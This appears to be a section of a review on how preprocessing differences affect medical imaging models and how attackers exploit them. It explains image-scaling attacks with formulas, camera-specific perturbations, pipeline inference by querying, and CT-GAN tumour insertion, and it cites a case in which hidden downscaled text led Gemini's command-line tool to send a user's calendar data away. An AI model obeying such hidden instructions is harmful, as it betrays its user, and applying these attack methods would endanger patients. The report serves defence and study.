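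Even careful developers make different choices after that. The saliency study applied the lookup tables in the header, which adjust contrast for display, and shrank the X-rays to 320 pixels. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) started from raw pixel values and shrank the images to 224 pixels. *Collaborative Training of Medical Artificial Intelligence Models with non-uniform Labels* (2022) used the same Vietnamese collection but added histogram equalisation, which spreads the grey levels more evenly, and resized the images to 512 pixels. Each pipeline is reasonable for a model trained on its output. If a hospital fed one pipeline's images to a model trained on another's, the only warning might be an error about image size, and many networks would not give even that because they accept any size.

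All three stretch each X-ray so that its darkest pixel becomes 0 and its brightest becomes the maximum. One bright object can therefore change every other pixel. Suppose tissue pixels in an X-ray range from 500 to 2,500 and a radiographer's metal marker has a value of 4,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, tissue at 2,000 becomes 0.43 with the marker in the picture and 0.75 without it. A hospital that crops out its markers will therefore get different greys for the same lungs than one that leaves them in.

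### The CT window

CT covers a much wider range of densities than a picture can show clearly, so the pipeline picks a window. It sets everything below the lower limit $a$ to 0 and everything above the upper limit $b$ to 1, and spreads the densities in between evenly. A density of $h$ Hounsfield units becomes

$$v = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{h-a}{b-a}\right)\right)$$

*COVID-19 Pneumonia Diagnosis Using a Simple 2D Deep Learning Framework* used a lung window from −1,350 to 150 Hounsfield units (HU). *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) used a soft-tissue window from −160 to 240 HU for abdominal CT. When each window is scaled to a range of 0 to 1, tissue at 40 HU becomes (40 + 1,350)/1,500, or 0.93, with the lung window and (40 + 160)/400, or 0.50, with the soft-tissue window. The table gives the scaled values for other typical densities.

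| Material | Hounsfield units | Lung window | Soft-tissue window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | −1,000 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Healthy lung | −850 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Fat | −100 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Water | 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Soft tissue | 40 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Soft tissue with contrast dye | 100 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

When a lung model receives the soft-tissue version of a scan, the lungs appear black. When a liver model receives the lung version of the same patient's file, the image is an almost uniform pale grey, and the dye changes the tissue's pixel value by 0.04 instead of 0.15.

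Preprocessing software can use the right window but the wrong scale. The abdominal pipeline scales values to between −1 and 1, so 40 units becomes 0. If another hospital's software used the same window but scaled values to between 0 and 1, it would convert 40 units to 0.50, which corresponds to 140 units on the model's scale.

Some pipelines choose the window from a scan's label. *Manekko* (2026) trained a 3D model on CTs with one window for scans labelled as lung, another for abdominal organs and a wide one for everything else. Normalisation then maps tissue at 40 Hounsfield units to 1.11, −0.62 or 0.39, depending only on the label. A model trained on all three windows may well tolerate these differences, but a clinical product that worked this way would rely on a body-part field that hospitals may fill in differently.

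### Shrinking the image

A chest X-ray can be ten times as wide as the 224 pixels that many models expect. The usual way to resize it is bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the four pixels around the matching point in the original. This works well for enlarging, but when an image shrinks tenfold in each dimension, each new pixel represents 100 old ones and the program still reads only four. This can cause accidental errors, and *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) shows how an attacker can exploit it.

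Suppose a tiny calcification covers a square of two by two pixels, with a brightness of 1.0 on a background of 0.2. It can sit in 100 positions relative to the grid of new pixels. In 91 of them, it misses the four pixels that the program reads, and it vanishes. In one, it covers all four, and the new pixel is as bright as the calcification. In the other eight, the new pixel's brightness is somewhere in between. Errors like these, which depend on where the calcification falls on the grid, are called aliasing.

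Antialiasing prevents aliasing artifacts by averaging over a wider area before picking values. If the calcification lay within one block, a plain average of all 100 pixels would be 0.232, and if it straddled several, each would get a fainter trace. So the calcification always leaves a weak mark. A model trained on antialiased images has learned to detect weak marks, but at a hospital whose software does not antialias, the calcification would usually be missing from the image and occasionally appear as a bright dot.

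Common libraries resize images differently by default. Pillow's bilinear resizing averages every contributing pixel, according to Pillow's *Concepts*, but only since version 2.7.0, which changed almost all of Pillow's filters. OpenCV defaults to four-pixel bilinear interpolation, although its *Geometric Transformations of Images* recommends a different method for shrinking. TensorFlow's *tf.image.resize* and keras3's *op_image_resize* both have an antialiasing option that is off by default.

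PyTorch was the most confusing because the same resizing command antialiased images in Pillow's format but not images stored as tensors, the arrays that networks work on. The older documentation for PyTorch's *Resize* warned that this could cause "significant differences in the performance of a network". Since version 0.17 of PyTorch's image library, the command has antialiased both by default. That was an improvement, but a hospital that upgraded the library while using an existing model could have changed the model's inputs without changing its own code.

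According to a bug report reposted in Lightrun's *Resize transform produces aliasing artifacts*, the medical-imaging library MONAI produced aliasing when it shrank three-dimensional scans, because the PyTorch function it relied on could not antialias volumes. Later versions may have fixed this.

### Normalisation, bias fields and stains

The pipeline usually also puts the values on a standard scale, which is hardest for MRI because its units are arbitrary. One method subtracts the scan's average from each value and divides by the spread of the values. Another, Nyúl standardisation, stretches each scan's brightness range to fit a template computed from the training images. The template is effectively part of the model. If a second hospital computes a new template from its own scans, the program will run normally, but the same tissue will get a different value.

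Mills, Conaghan and Relton (2026), in *A Systematic Benchmark of Intensity Normalisation Methods for 3D Knee MRI Segmentation*, compared seven normalisation methods on a network that outlines the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. The overlap with outlines drawn by people was about 89% on scans from the training collection and between 78.3% and 79.1% on scans from another collection. The choice of method explained only 0.5% of the variation in overlap in the second collection. This suggests that the choice matters little when scans are normalised in the same way in training and in use. The study did not measure the effect of a mismatch, because each version of the network was tested on scans normalised in the same way as its training scans.

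Many MRI pipelines also correct the bias field, a gradual change in brightness across a scan caused by the receiver coils. A hospital may not be able to find out how a model's developers did this. Of the papers on brain-imaging systems in the review *Automated neuroradiological support systems for multiple cerebrovascular disease markers* (2024), one named its correction method, another stated only that intensities were normalised, and a third did not mention preprocessing. The equivalent in pathology is stain normalisation, which recolours a slide to match a reference slide, so two laboratories can run the same program with different reference slides and get different colours.

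Better reporting would help, but it needs more detail than guidelines recommend. *Best Practices and Scoring System on Reviewing A.I. based Medical Imaging Papers* (2022) includes a model description that gives the CT window, bit depth, normalisation, padding and final size, but not the resizing library or interpolation method. Two hospitals could follow that description exactly and still produce different images.

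### What the mismatches cost

The best measurements come from ordinary photographs. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, shrank the same photographs of faces with several libraries. They compared the results using FID, which measures the distance between two sets of images based on how a network represents them and is 0 for identical sets. Changing only the filter within Pillow gave an FID of 0.64. Switching from Pillow to TensorFlow or PyTorch, neither of which antialiased in this test, gave about 4.3, which is larger than the FID of 2.98 between real faces and artificial ones from a good image generator.

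*SysNoise* measured accuracy, which FID does not. It trained more than 20 networks to recognise everyday objects using one set of software, then tested them with different software. ResNet-50, a widely used network, started at 76.4% accuracy. It lost an average of 1.0 percentage point with a different decoder and 0.75 with a different resizing method (1.7 at worst). With all the mismatches combined, including some inside the network such as lower numerical precision, it lost 3.95 points and became less accurate than the smaller ResNet-34. Larger networks generally lost less, while a network small enough for a microcontroller lost up to 9.3 points from resizing alone.

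Another experiment trained ResNet-50 with one resizing method and tested it with others. "Nearest" resizing copies a single pixel without averaging. The figures are accuracy percentages.

| Trained with | Tested with Pillow bilinear | Pillow nearest | OpenCV bilinear | OpenCV bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 74.1 |
| Pillow nearest | 74.9 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.1 |
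| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 76.4 |
| A random mixture | 76.2 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 76.3 |

In these tests, networks trained on smooth images lost up to 4.4 points on rough ones, while networks trained on rough images lost only 1.1 points on smooth ones. So switching to a better resizing method can still make an existing model perform worse. When Lohn turned antialiasing on for 1,000 ordinary photographs, accuracy also fell slightly, from 86.9% to 85.0% for one network and from 71.3% to 69.0% for another. He attributes the drop to blurring.

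These losses may understate the risk for small findings in medical images, because the object in a photograph is usually large and aliasing gets worse the more a picture shrinks. But the effect also depends on the task. When *SysNoise* tested networks that outline objects in street scenes, changing the decoder or the resizing method lowered the score by less than 0.1 points.

There is little medical evidence. Perhaps the clearest test of preprocessing alone is *The LUMirage* (Jena, Chaudhari and Gee, 2025). The researchers studied a network that registers brain MRIs, meaning that it warps one scan to line up with another. It did unexpectedly badly on scans of 208 × 256 × 256 voxels (3D pixels), a failure they call catastrophic. They eventually traced the failure to the padding around the head. When they cropped the same scans to 192 × 160 × 224, the size used in training, the network worked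 well. Changing the orientation of the scans made no significant difference, so it was hard to guess which step would matter.

Jena and colleagues also develop a conventional registration program that competes with such networks, so they have some stake in the result. But their code is public, and their cropping experiment is easy to repeat. A bigger limitation is that they tested only one network, and tested it on alignment rather than diagnosis.

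*WindowNet* also reports that reducing the bit depth of chest X-rays lowered AUC from 0.772 to 0.759. *Artificial Intelligence Pipeline for Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Detection* reports that exporting mammograms as 8-bit files lowered performance and that 16-bit files restored it. In both studies, the models seem to have been trained on the reduced images as well, in which case the drops reflect lost detail rather than a mismatch between training and test images.

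### What the safeguards catch

The most direct protection is to ship the whole preprocessing pipeline with the model, in one package with fixed library versions. The hospital then cannot pick a different window by mistake, and upgrading a library elsewhere does not affect the model. But the package controls only what happens after the file arrives. If the archive has recompressed the image or the scanner has filled in a header field incorrectly, the package will still process the wrong numbers. It may not fully control image decoding either, since some chips come with their own decoders.

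Reference images can catch some of these problems. The developer supplies a few files and, for each, the array of numbers that should reach the model and the score it should return. The hospital then checks that it gets the same results. Pillow's developers do this on a small scale in *test image resize*, where one check shrinks a picture to 64 by 64 pixels and compares it with a stored copy to make sure the library behaves the same on every platform. A medical set would need at least a MONOCHROME1 X-ray, a compressed file and a CT with a non-zero intercept.

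Comparing the arrays is better than comparing only the scores, because a score near 0 or 1 may barely change when the image is wrong. The comparison also needs to allow for harmless rounding differences between processors. The reference files should start in the hospital's archive, because loading them directly into the package would test only the part the developer already controls. Even then, the test cannot detect a problem that the reference files don't contain, such as an odd header from one local scanner. The hospital would also have to repeat the test after every update.

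To find out which steps need the most care, a developer could borrow a measure from *PRUE* (2026), which deals with satellite images. It runs a model with its original normalisation and with several plausible alternatives, and averages the absolute change in performance:

$$\Delta_{\text{prep}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left|m_{\text{ref}} - m_j\right|$$

Here $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the performance with the original normalisation, and $m_j$ is the performance with the $j$-th of $J$ alternatives. An average can hide one alternative with very poor performance, so the worst case is worth reporting too.

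Augmentation varies the training images at random to help the model tolerate a mismatch. In the last row of the resizing table, training on a mixture of resizing methods lowered the score by 0.4 points on Pillow bilinear images and nearly removed the losses on images resized by the other methods. For CT, *Random Window Augmentations for Deep Learning Robustness in CT* (2025) shifts and widens the window at random during training, before clipping. *View it like a radiologist* (2023) explains why the order matters. After a soft-tissue window, lung at −850 and lung at −700 are both 0, and no later change in brightness or contrast can separate them.

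General-purpose methods did much worse in *SysNoise*. No standard augmentation helped with every mismatch. Adversarial training, which uses perturbed images to make a network resist attacks, increased the accuracy losses from decoding and resizing. When the decoder changed, a method that adjusts the network to new images during use raised ResNet-50's average accuracy loss from 1.0 to 4.8 points.

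Augmentation has to include the preprocessing differences that the model will encounter, and developers may not think of them all. For example, training on slightly shifted soft-tissue windows does not expose a model to lung windows or inverted images. A model's tolerance of preprocessing differences can also hide a fault. If the scores look plausible with the wrong window, staff have less reason to check the pipeline, even though the model may be missing faint findings.

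## Attacks aimed at a particular preprocessing pipeline

Shrinking an image can accidentally erase a small calcification, and an attacker who knows how a hospital's software shrinks images can exploit the same weakness. Attackers can exploit other preprocessing steps in similar ways. An image altered this way may cause the model to make an error at one hospital but not at the next, even if both use the same weights.

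### One picture for the doctor, another for the model

In an image-scaling attack, a person who opens the file at full size sees one picture, but the model receives a different one after software shrinks the file. Lohn credits Xiao and colleagues with discovering the attack in 2017. It works because shrinking an image without antialiasing ignores most of the original pixels. The attacker writes the second picture into the few pixels the software uses and leaves the rest unchanged.

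When an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels shrinks to 256 by 256, each new pixel replaces a block of 16 old ones. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one of the 16, so it reads 65,536 of 1,048,576 pixels, or about 6%. Bilinear resizing reads four of the 16, or 25%. The shares for other sizes, all shrinking to 256, are:

| Original width | Read by nearest neighbour | Read by bilinear |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25% | 100% |
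| 1,024 | 6% | 25% |
| 1,280 | 4% | 4% |
| 2,560 | 1% | 4% |

At a width of 1,280, the image shrinks exactly fivefold, so each point that bilinear resizing samples falls at the centre of an original pixel. The neighbouring pixels then get no weight, and the two methods give the same result. The top row covers the typical CT slice, which is usually 512 pixels wide. Halving it with bilinear resizing uses every pixel equally, so an attacker has nowhere to hide a second picture. X-rays and mammograms are much larger and more exposed.

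When bilinear resizing shrinks an image tenfold in each dimension, it reads only four pixels from each block of 100. If a block has a brightness of 0.2, an attacker can make the model receive 0.8 by raising those four pixels to 0.8. The block's average brightness rises only to 0.224, so it looks almost the same from a normal viewing distance. With a fourfold reduction, the average would rise to 0.35, which is much easier to notice.

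The attacker looks for the smallest change that produces the wanted result:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \operatorname{scale}(S+\Delta) - T \rVert_\infty \le \tau$$

$S$ is the picture that people should see, $T$ is the small picture meant for the model and $\Delta$ is the change to $S$. The tolerance $\tau$ is the largest difference allowed between any pixel of $T$ and the corresponding pixel the model receives. The model's weights do not appear in the formula. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) emphasises that the attack does not depend on the learning algorithm. The attacker needs to know only the resizing method and the model's input size. In a sense the model makes no mistake, since it correctly classifies the picture it receives, so training it to resist adversarial perturbations would not help.

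Lohn tested the attack on 1,000 photographs, each with another photograph hidden inside it. The attack was built for the Inception network's 299-pixel input size. Inception classified the hidden picture correctly 86.6% of the time, which is about its normal accuracy, and the visible one 0.2% of the time. VGG16, which takes 224-pixel images, never identified the hidden picture, but its accuracy on the visible pictures fell by about half, to 34.3%, because stray pixels from the hidden ones ended up in its input. An image built for one site's input size might therefore still cause errors at another, but the attacker would not control the result. Lohn also made one file that looked like a sloth to people, a shark at Inception's input size and a boat at VGG16's.

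Image-scaling attacks can also hide a backdoor in training data. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) added a small black square to some training images and gave those images a false label. With 5% of the images altered, the network assigned the false label to almost any new image with the square. The backdoor worked equally well when a scaling attack hid the square until the software shrank the image. At full size, the only sign of the square was faint noise in one corner. The experiment used photographs enlarged from 32 to 256 pixels wide.

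Researchers have also fooled commercial products. In *Adversarial RAW*, Li and Chen (2022) report that all their attack images fooled Baidu's animal classifier. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits hid text in images so that it became readable only after downscaling (*Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*). Google's Gemini command-line tool followed the hidden instructions and sent a user's calendar data to an outside address. These attacks were demonstrations, and when TU Braunschweig (2020) announced a defence against scaling attacks, Konrad Rieck, who helped develop it, said that nobody had reported a real case.

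There seems to be no published test of resizing attacks on medical images. Resizing works the same way on an X-ray as on any other image, so an unprotected X-ray product would probably be vulnerable to anyone able to alter its image files. A radiologist might see collapsed lungs while the model received an image of healthy ones, and the patient would wait longer on the worklist. But radiologists zoom in on images far more than most people do, and Lohn notes that the regular pattern of altered pixels becomes visible at full scale.

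### What antialiasing stops

Antialiasing removes the weakness because it makes every pixel contribute to the downscaled image. In the tenfold example, averaging the whole block gives the model 0.224 instead of 0.8. When Lohn switched antialiasing on, Inception classified 82.1% of the attacked images as the visible picture and 0.3% as the hidden one. Quiring and colleagues tested their own defence against attackers who knew about it, and they say it prevents every variant of the attack.

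Their approach includes an alternative, a median filter, for systems that have to keep their old resizing method. The filter first replaces each pixel that the resizing will read with the median of its neighbourhood, so that a few altered pixels lose their influence. This is sensible for photographs but could be a poor choice for mammograms, because a calcification two pixels wide is also a small group of pixels that differ from their neighbours, and the filter might remove it along with the attack. Antialiasing would leave a faint trace of the calcification, although it can be much slower on large images.

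*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* by Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) is less optimistic, concluding that most scaling defences are ineffective when the attack also exploits the model behind them. The two results are compatible because they concern different attackers. Swapping in a whole new picture requires large changes to the pixels the model receives, which averaging prevents, but an adversarial perturbation needs only small changes. To raise one averaged pixel by 0.02, an attacker can raise all 100 pixels in the block by 0.02. Antialiasing therefore helps a hospital only by forcing the attacker back to ordinary evasion, which is harder because it depends on the model.

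### Detecting a hidden picture

Antialiasing can stop a scaling attack without anyone noticing it, so a hospital that wants to find the attacker also needs detection. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) studies two approaches. The first looks for peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, which describes the image as a sum of waves. The altered pixels are regularly spaced, which produces peaks at positions that can be computed from the original and final image sizes. The second compares pixels directly, for instance by shrinking the image, enlarging it again and checking whether it still looks like the original.

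The researchers set each detector to raise false alarms on about 1% of untouched photographs. They tested it on equal numbers of attacked and untouched photographs, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the average accuracy across several resizing methods and libraries.

| Detector | Whole picture replaced | Small trigger added |
|---|---|---|
| Position of frequency peaks | 100.0% | 81.0% |
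| Strength of frequency peaks | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Comparison with a median-filtered copy | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 98.5% | 49.7% |
| Comparison of filtered patches | 96.5% | 76.4% |

The right-hand column is probably more relevant to medicine, because an attacker hiding a nodule would replace only a small patch of lung. Even when the attacker replaces the whole picture, the left-hand column may be too optimistic. The test paired unrelated photographs, such as a sloth and a shark, whereas two chest X-rays look much more alike. Quiring and Rieck found that an attacker could evade earlier detectors by matching the brightness of the two pictures, and that this worked best when the pictures were already similar.

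The researchers then let the attacker know which detector was in use. By adding false peaks to the spectrum, the attacker lowered the peak-position detector's accuracy to about 50% for whole-picture attacks, and 98% of those attacks still worked, though the images lost some brightness and contrast. Pixel comparisons should be harder to evade, because the attacker would have to change the neighbouring pixels too, and the hidden picture would start to show. Quiring and colleagues base that claim on earlier tests of the filters and on how enlargement works. They did not attack the patch-based detector, and they acknowledge that spreading a trigger over several patches might defeat it. They recommend using both kinds of detector together.

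A hospital's archive may send the same X-ray to several products with different input sizes. The peaks would be in a different place for each size, so the archive would have to check them all. The false-alarm rate might also differ from the rate for photographs, because some X-rays contain fine, regular lines from the grid that blocks scattered radiation, and regular patterns can produce peaks of their own. In the photographs, a car's radiator grille set off an older detector, though the newer ones check only the expected positions.

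### Fooling one camera and sparing the others

An attack can also be specific to the hardware. A digital camera's image signal processor is a chip that turns sensor data into a finished picture by filling in missing colours, removing noise and adjusting tones. Manufacturers keep the details secret. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) built attacks that fooled a classifier when its images came from one such processor, but not when they came from others.

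Researchers displayed 1,000 ordinary photographs on a monitor and captured them with a single camera. They sent the raw sensor data through four processors. Two were commercial chips for car cameras, the ARM Mali C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2, and two were simple programs. All four fed the same network. The attacker added a perturbation to the raw data and tried to make the network choose a particular wrong class.

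PGD needs a gradient, which a sealed chip does not provide. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to imitate each chip, using pairs of raw data and finished images. Because the attacker knows the network's weights, they can trace the classifier's error back through it to the raw data. The first version produced convincing images but often unreliable gradients, because it had learned from normal images, while the attack depends on how the chip processes slightly perturbed ones. Running perturbed images through the real chip and training the network further on the results largely solved this.

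To spare the other cameras, the attacker minimises a sum:

$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big) + \sum_{i} \lambda_i\, L\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the raw data, $\delta$ the perturbation and $t$ the wrong class the attacker wants. The function $f$ is the target camera's processor followed by the classifier, and each $f_i$ is the equivalent for a camera the attack should not affect. The first term is small when the target camera's output is $t$. The other terms are small when the other cameras' outputs do not change, and the weights $\lambda_i$ set how much each of these terms counts. In the results below, an attack succeeds when the target's output is $t$, while for the other processors any wrong class counts as an error.

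| Target and method | Success on target | Errors on the other chip | Errors on the two programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius, others ignored | 93.5% | 28.4% | 31.3% and 39.7% |
| Movidius, others spared | 92.2% | 4.3% | 0% and 0% |
| ARM, others ignored | 94.4% | 34.3% | 14.5% and 18.7% |
| ARM, others spared | 93.8% | 4.8% | 0% and 0% |

The attack was hardly less effective when it also had to spare the other cameras. A linear approximation helps explain why. Let $a$ and $b$ be the gradients of the loss with respect to the raw data, computed through processors A and B. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the two losses by about $a \cdot \delta$ and $b \cdot \delta$. If the attacker allows only perturbations for which $b \cdot \delta = 0$, the largest possible effect on A is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $a$ and $b$. Even if the processors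 are so similar that $c$ is 0.9, 44% of the effect remains. An attack that is stronger than it needs to be can still succeed after that reduction. It can therefore fool the model through one processor without fooling it through the other, unless the two are nearly identical.

A second experiment used the same processor with different lenses. This time the attacker altered the picture on the monitor, so the perturbation had to pass through the lens. It fooled the camera with the target lens about 90% of the time and the camera with the other lens less than 10% of the time. The perturbation had to be larger than in an attack on the finished image, because some of it faded before reaching the sensor.

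A central test laboratory could miss attacks like these if it ran the suspect raw data through its own processor, because the model would then usually give the right answer. If the hospital sent the finished image instead, the target processor would already have turned the perturbation into its harmful form, and the laboratory's copy of the model should fail in the same way. In a scaling attack, even the archived file has not yet been resized, so a vendor that reran it with another input size or with antialiasing might get the right answer and conclude that the hospital had made a mistake.

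A hospital could also use this kind of disagreement to detect possible attacks, by processing each image with two different resizing methods and flagging any scan whose score changed a lot. To detect a camera-specific attack, it would need the raw data and a second processor, and hospitals often don't keep raw data. An attacker who knew about the check could try to fool both pipelines, but would then lose the advantage of leaving one unaffected.

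These attacks also take considerable effort. To leave a particular camera unaffected, the attacker needs a model that imitates it, and training that model requires running many images through the real processor. The attacker also has to reach the raw data or control what is in front of the lens. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* by Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) rates the processor attack and three scaling attacks as medium risks for self-driving cars, 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. Their impact would be major, but they require expertise, and some also require earlier access to the vehicle's software. The review also notes that little security research deals with image processors.

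Li and Chen combined the two ideas. They altered raw data so that a processor turned it into an image with a second picture hidden inside, which appeared after resizing. Using a stand-in for an open-source processor, they made the hidden picture appear in every test, but with one of the two resizing methods, the changes for two of the five hidden pictures slightly exceeded the limit they had set to keep them inconspicuous. Applying an average or median filter to the raw data reduced the success rate to zero, but they did not test an attacker who expected the filter.

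All of these camera experiments used everyday photographs. Retinal cameras, endoscopes and the cameras used to photograph moles have similar processors, so the same kind of attack on them is plausible. CT and MRI machines compute their images from very different measurements, and nobody appears to have shown that a learned approximation of their reconstruction software would be accurate enough for such an attack.

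### Working out an unknown pipeline

An attacker who ignores the preprocessing pipeline can waste most of their effort. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured this in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* for attackers who can submit images and see only the resulting label. Such attackers repeatedly adjust an image, using the labels to search for the smallest change that makes the model err. The table gives the average size of that change for one such attack on a photograph classifier, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. A smaller number means a stronger attack.

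| Preprocessing | Attack ignores it | Attack allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | not applicable |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear resizing from 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

With bilinear resizing, the uninformed attacker needed a change seven times as large as with no preprocessing. Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side keeps one pixel in 20.9. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all the pixels, only that share of its squared size reaches the model, so the whole change has to be $\sqrt{20.9}$, or 4.57, times as large. Multiplying 3.6 by 4.57 gives the 16.5 in the table. The gap remained after the attacks levelled off at around 10,000 queries.

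Finding out which pipeline a model uses took very few queries. The attacker first searches for two images that differ by a single brightness step in one pixel but get different labels. This takes about 40 queries and produces a pair so close to the model's decision boundary that almost any disturbance will change a label. Next, the attacker guesses a pipeline, such as bilinear resizing to 224 pixels, and alters both images in ways that this pipeline would erase. If the guess is right, the model receives the same input as before and the labels stay the same. Otherwise, at least one label will probably change.

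Sitawarin and colleagues tried to identify preprocessing steps by querying publicly hosted models whose settings they could check afterwards. Identifying a resizing step from a list of common ones took about 49 queries on average, a crop 52 and a JPEG setting 70. When the output could be any size from 200 to 800 pixels, the average rose to 632. An attacker has to do this only once for each pipeline, so keeping the settings secret does little to protect a system that outsiders can query.

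Hospital software is usually harder to query, since each scan belongs to a patient and an order, and hundreds of nearly identical images would stand out. An insider or another customer of the same product might still be able to send enough queries. The method also works only if the right pipeline is on the attacker's list of candidates. The models tested were ordinary photograph classifiers, and a list for medical models would also have to include CT windows, bit depths and the treatment of header fields. Shipping one fixed pipeline to every hospital is the best protection against accidents, but it means an attacker has to identify the pipeline only once.

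How much a wrong guess about preprocessing weakens an attack depends on the preprocessing step. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, gave the attacker the exact face-recognition model but the wrong preprocessing. They perturbed 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities and counted an attack as successful if the system no longer matched the photograph to the right person. When attacker and system used the same program to find and crop the face, at least 99% of attacks succeeded. With different cropping programs, the success rate fell as low as 22%, but it stayed above 90% for many mismatched pairs, partly because each system had its own threshold for a match.

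The interpolation method made little difference, except that one attack hardly worked when computed with nearest-neighbour resizing. This is consistent with the scaling experiments, because Croft and colleagues used antialiasing where it applied and spread their perturbations over the face, so no small set of pixels determined the result.

An attacker who is unsure which pipeline a hospital uses can design a perturbation to work against several. Croft and colleagues computed perturbations over a random mixture of crops and resizing methods. For one attack and one mismatched cropping program, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90%. The perturbation became weaker against the pipeline it had originally targeted but still succeeded there every time.

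Cropping interfered with the attack even when the attacker had guessed correctly. The perturbation slightly shifted the box that the program drew around the face, so the network received a crop the attacker had not planned for. Some medical pipelines also find the lungs or the breast and crop to them before classifying the image. Attacks on these pipelines might have the same problem, but the evidence so far comes only from faces.

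## Tampering with scanners and stored images

Most of the attacks described so far require someone to change an image before the model receives it, which an attacker could do at several points in a hospital network. The control workstation beside a scanner, typically a Windows PC, handles every scan the machine makes. The scans then cross a network link to the archive, and radiologists open copies on their own computers. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) maps these points and how an attacker could reach them. Even an archive with no direct internet connection usually shares a network with computers that have one, such as the PC used to book appointments.

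An attacker might be able to change how people and software read a scan by editing the file header, without altering the pixels. For example, a lung nodule 10 pixels across measures 6 mm if the header gives the pixel width as 0.6 mm, but 8 mm if someone changes that field to 0.8 mm. Most nodules under 8 mm are benign, so the change could affect whether the patient gets further tests. This example is hypothetical, and Mirsky and colleagues altered the pixels instead.

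### A demonstration in a working hospital

With a hospital's permission, the researchers waited one night until cleaners opened the doors to the radiology department. They took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the rest of the network. They could then control the small computer wirelessly from a waiting room about 20 metres away.

To check that they could intercept scans, the researchers scanned a medical dummy. The workstation sent the scan over the network twice, once unencrypted to an internal web viewer and once to the archive over a connection that should have encrypted it. The second transmission was readable too. Within ten minutes, the researchers had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

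The archive's supplier, which had over 2,000 installations worldwide, said its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". Some older scanners and databases cannot handle encryption. One hospital in 2019 can't show how common the problem is now, but newer tests of archive software, described below, found similar defaults.

### Adding and removing tumours

The program that altered the scans is also called CT-GAN. It uses generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images, another classifies them as real or generated, and both improve through training. Mirsky and colleagues trained one such pair to add cancers, using 169 real nodules, each 10 to 16 mm across. They trained another to remove cancers, using places that contained only tiny benign nodules. The program cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the middle and fills the gap with tissue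 that matches its surroundings.

Three radiologists then read 80 complete chest CTs without knowing that anyone had tampered with some of them. The program had added cancers to 30 and removed them from another 30, and the remaining 20 were genuine. A cancer-detection model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017 read the same scans.

| Reader | Added cancer diagnosed as real | Removed cancer missed |
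|---|---|---|
| Radiologist with 2 years' experience | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Radiologist with 5 years' experience | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Radiologist with 7 years' experience | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Detection model | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

On the 20 genuine scans, the four readers made only one error between them. For the removed cancers, the paper's text gives higher figures than its table. According to the text, the radiologists missed 94% and the model missed all of them, but the table gives 81 of 90, or 90%, for the radiologists. The difference hardly changes the conclusion. The radiologists thought a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

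Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still accepted 60% of the added cancers as real and failed to notice 87% of the removals. These percentages are rough, because each radiologist saw only five scans of each kind. The warning also led to a significant number of false alarms.

The researchers also tried a cruder method, pasting ready-made tumours into ten scans. One radiologist recognised all ten as fakes but also rejected three of ten genuine cancers.

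The scans in these trials came from a public research collection, so nobody tested the whole attack from a hospital's scanner to a diagnosis. In practice, a doctor might have an earlier scan for comparison or order another one, and a biopsy of a fake tumour would find no cancer. The attacker could tamper with the follow-up scan too, and Mirsky and colleagues say their method can make a false nodule appear to grow. An attacker with some of the motives discussed earlier would only need to frighten the patient for a few weeks.

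### Altering the anatomy or only the model's answer

CT-GAN changes the anatomy that the radiologist sees, whereas an adversarial perturbation affects only the software's output. As with an image-scaling attack, training the model to resist perturbations would not help. A second model or radiologist would probably report the same false tumour, so a hospital would need evidence from outside the image to detect the tampering.

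CT-GAN also requires no knowledge of the hospital's model, so differences in weights or preprocessing, which can make a perturbation fail, offer little protection against it. An attacker who can already rewrite scans has reason to use a perturbation instead only if they want to mislead the software while the image still looks right to anyone who checks it.

### Tampering before there is an image

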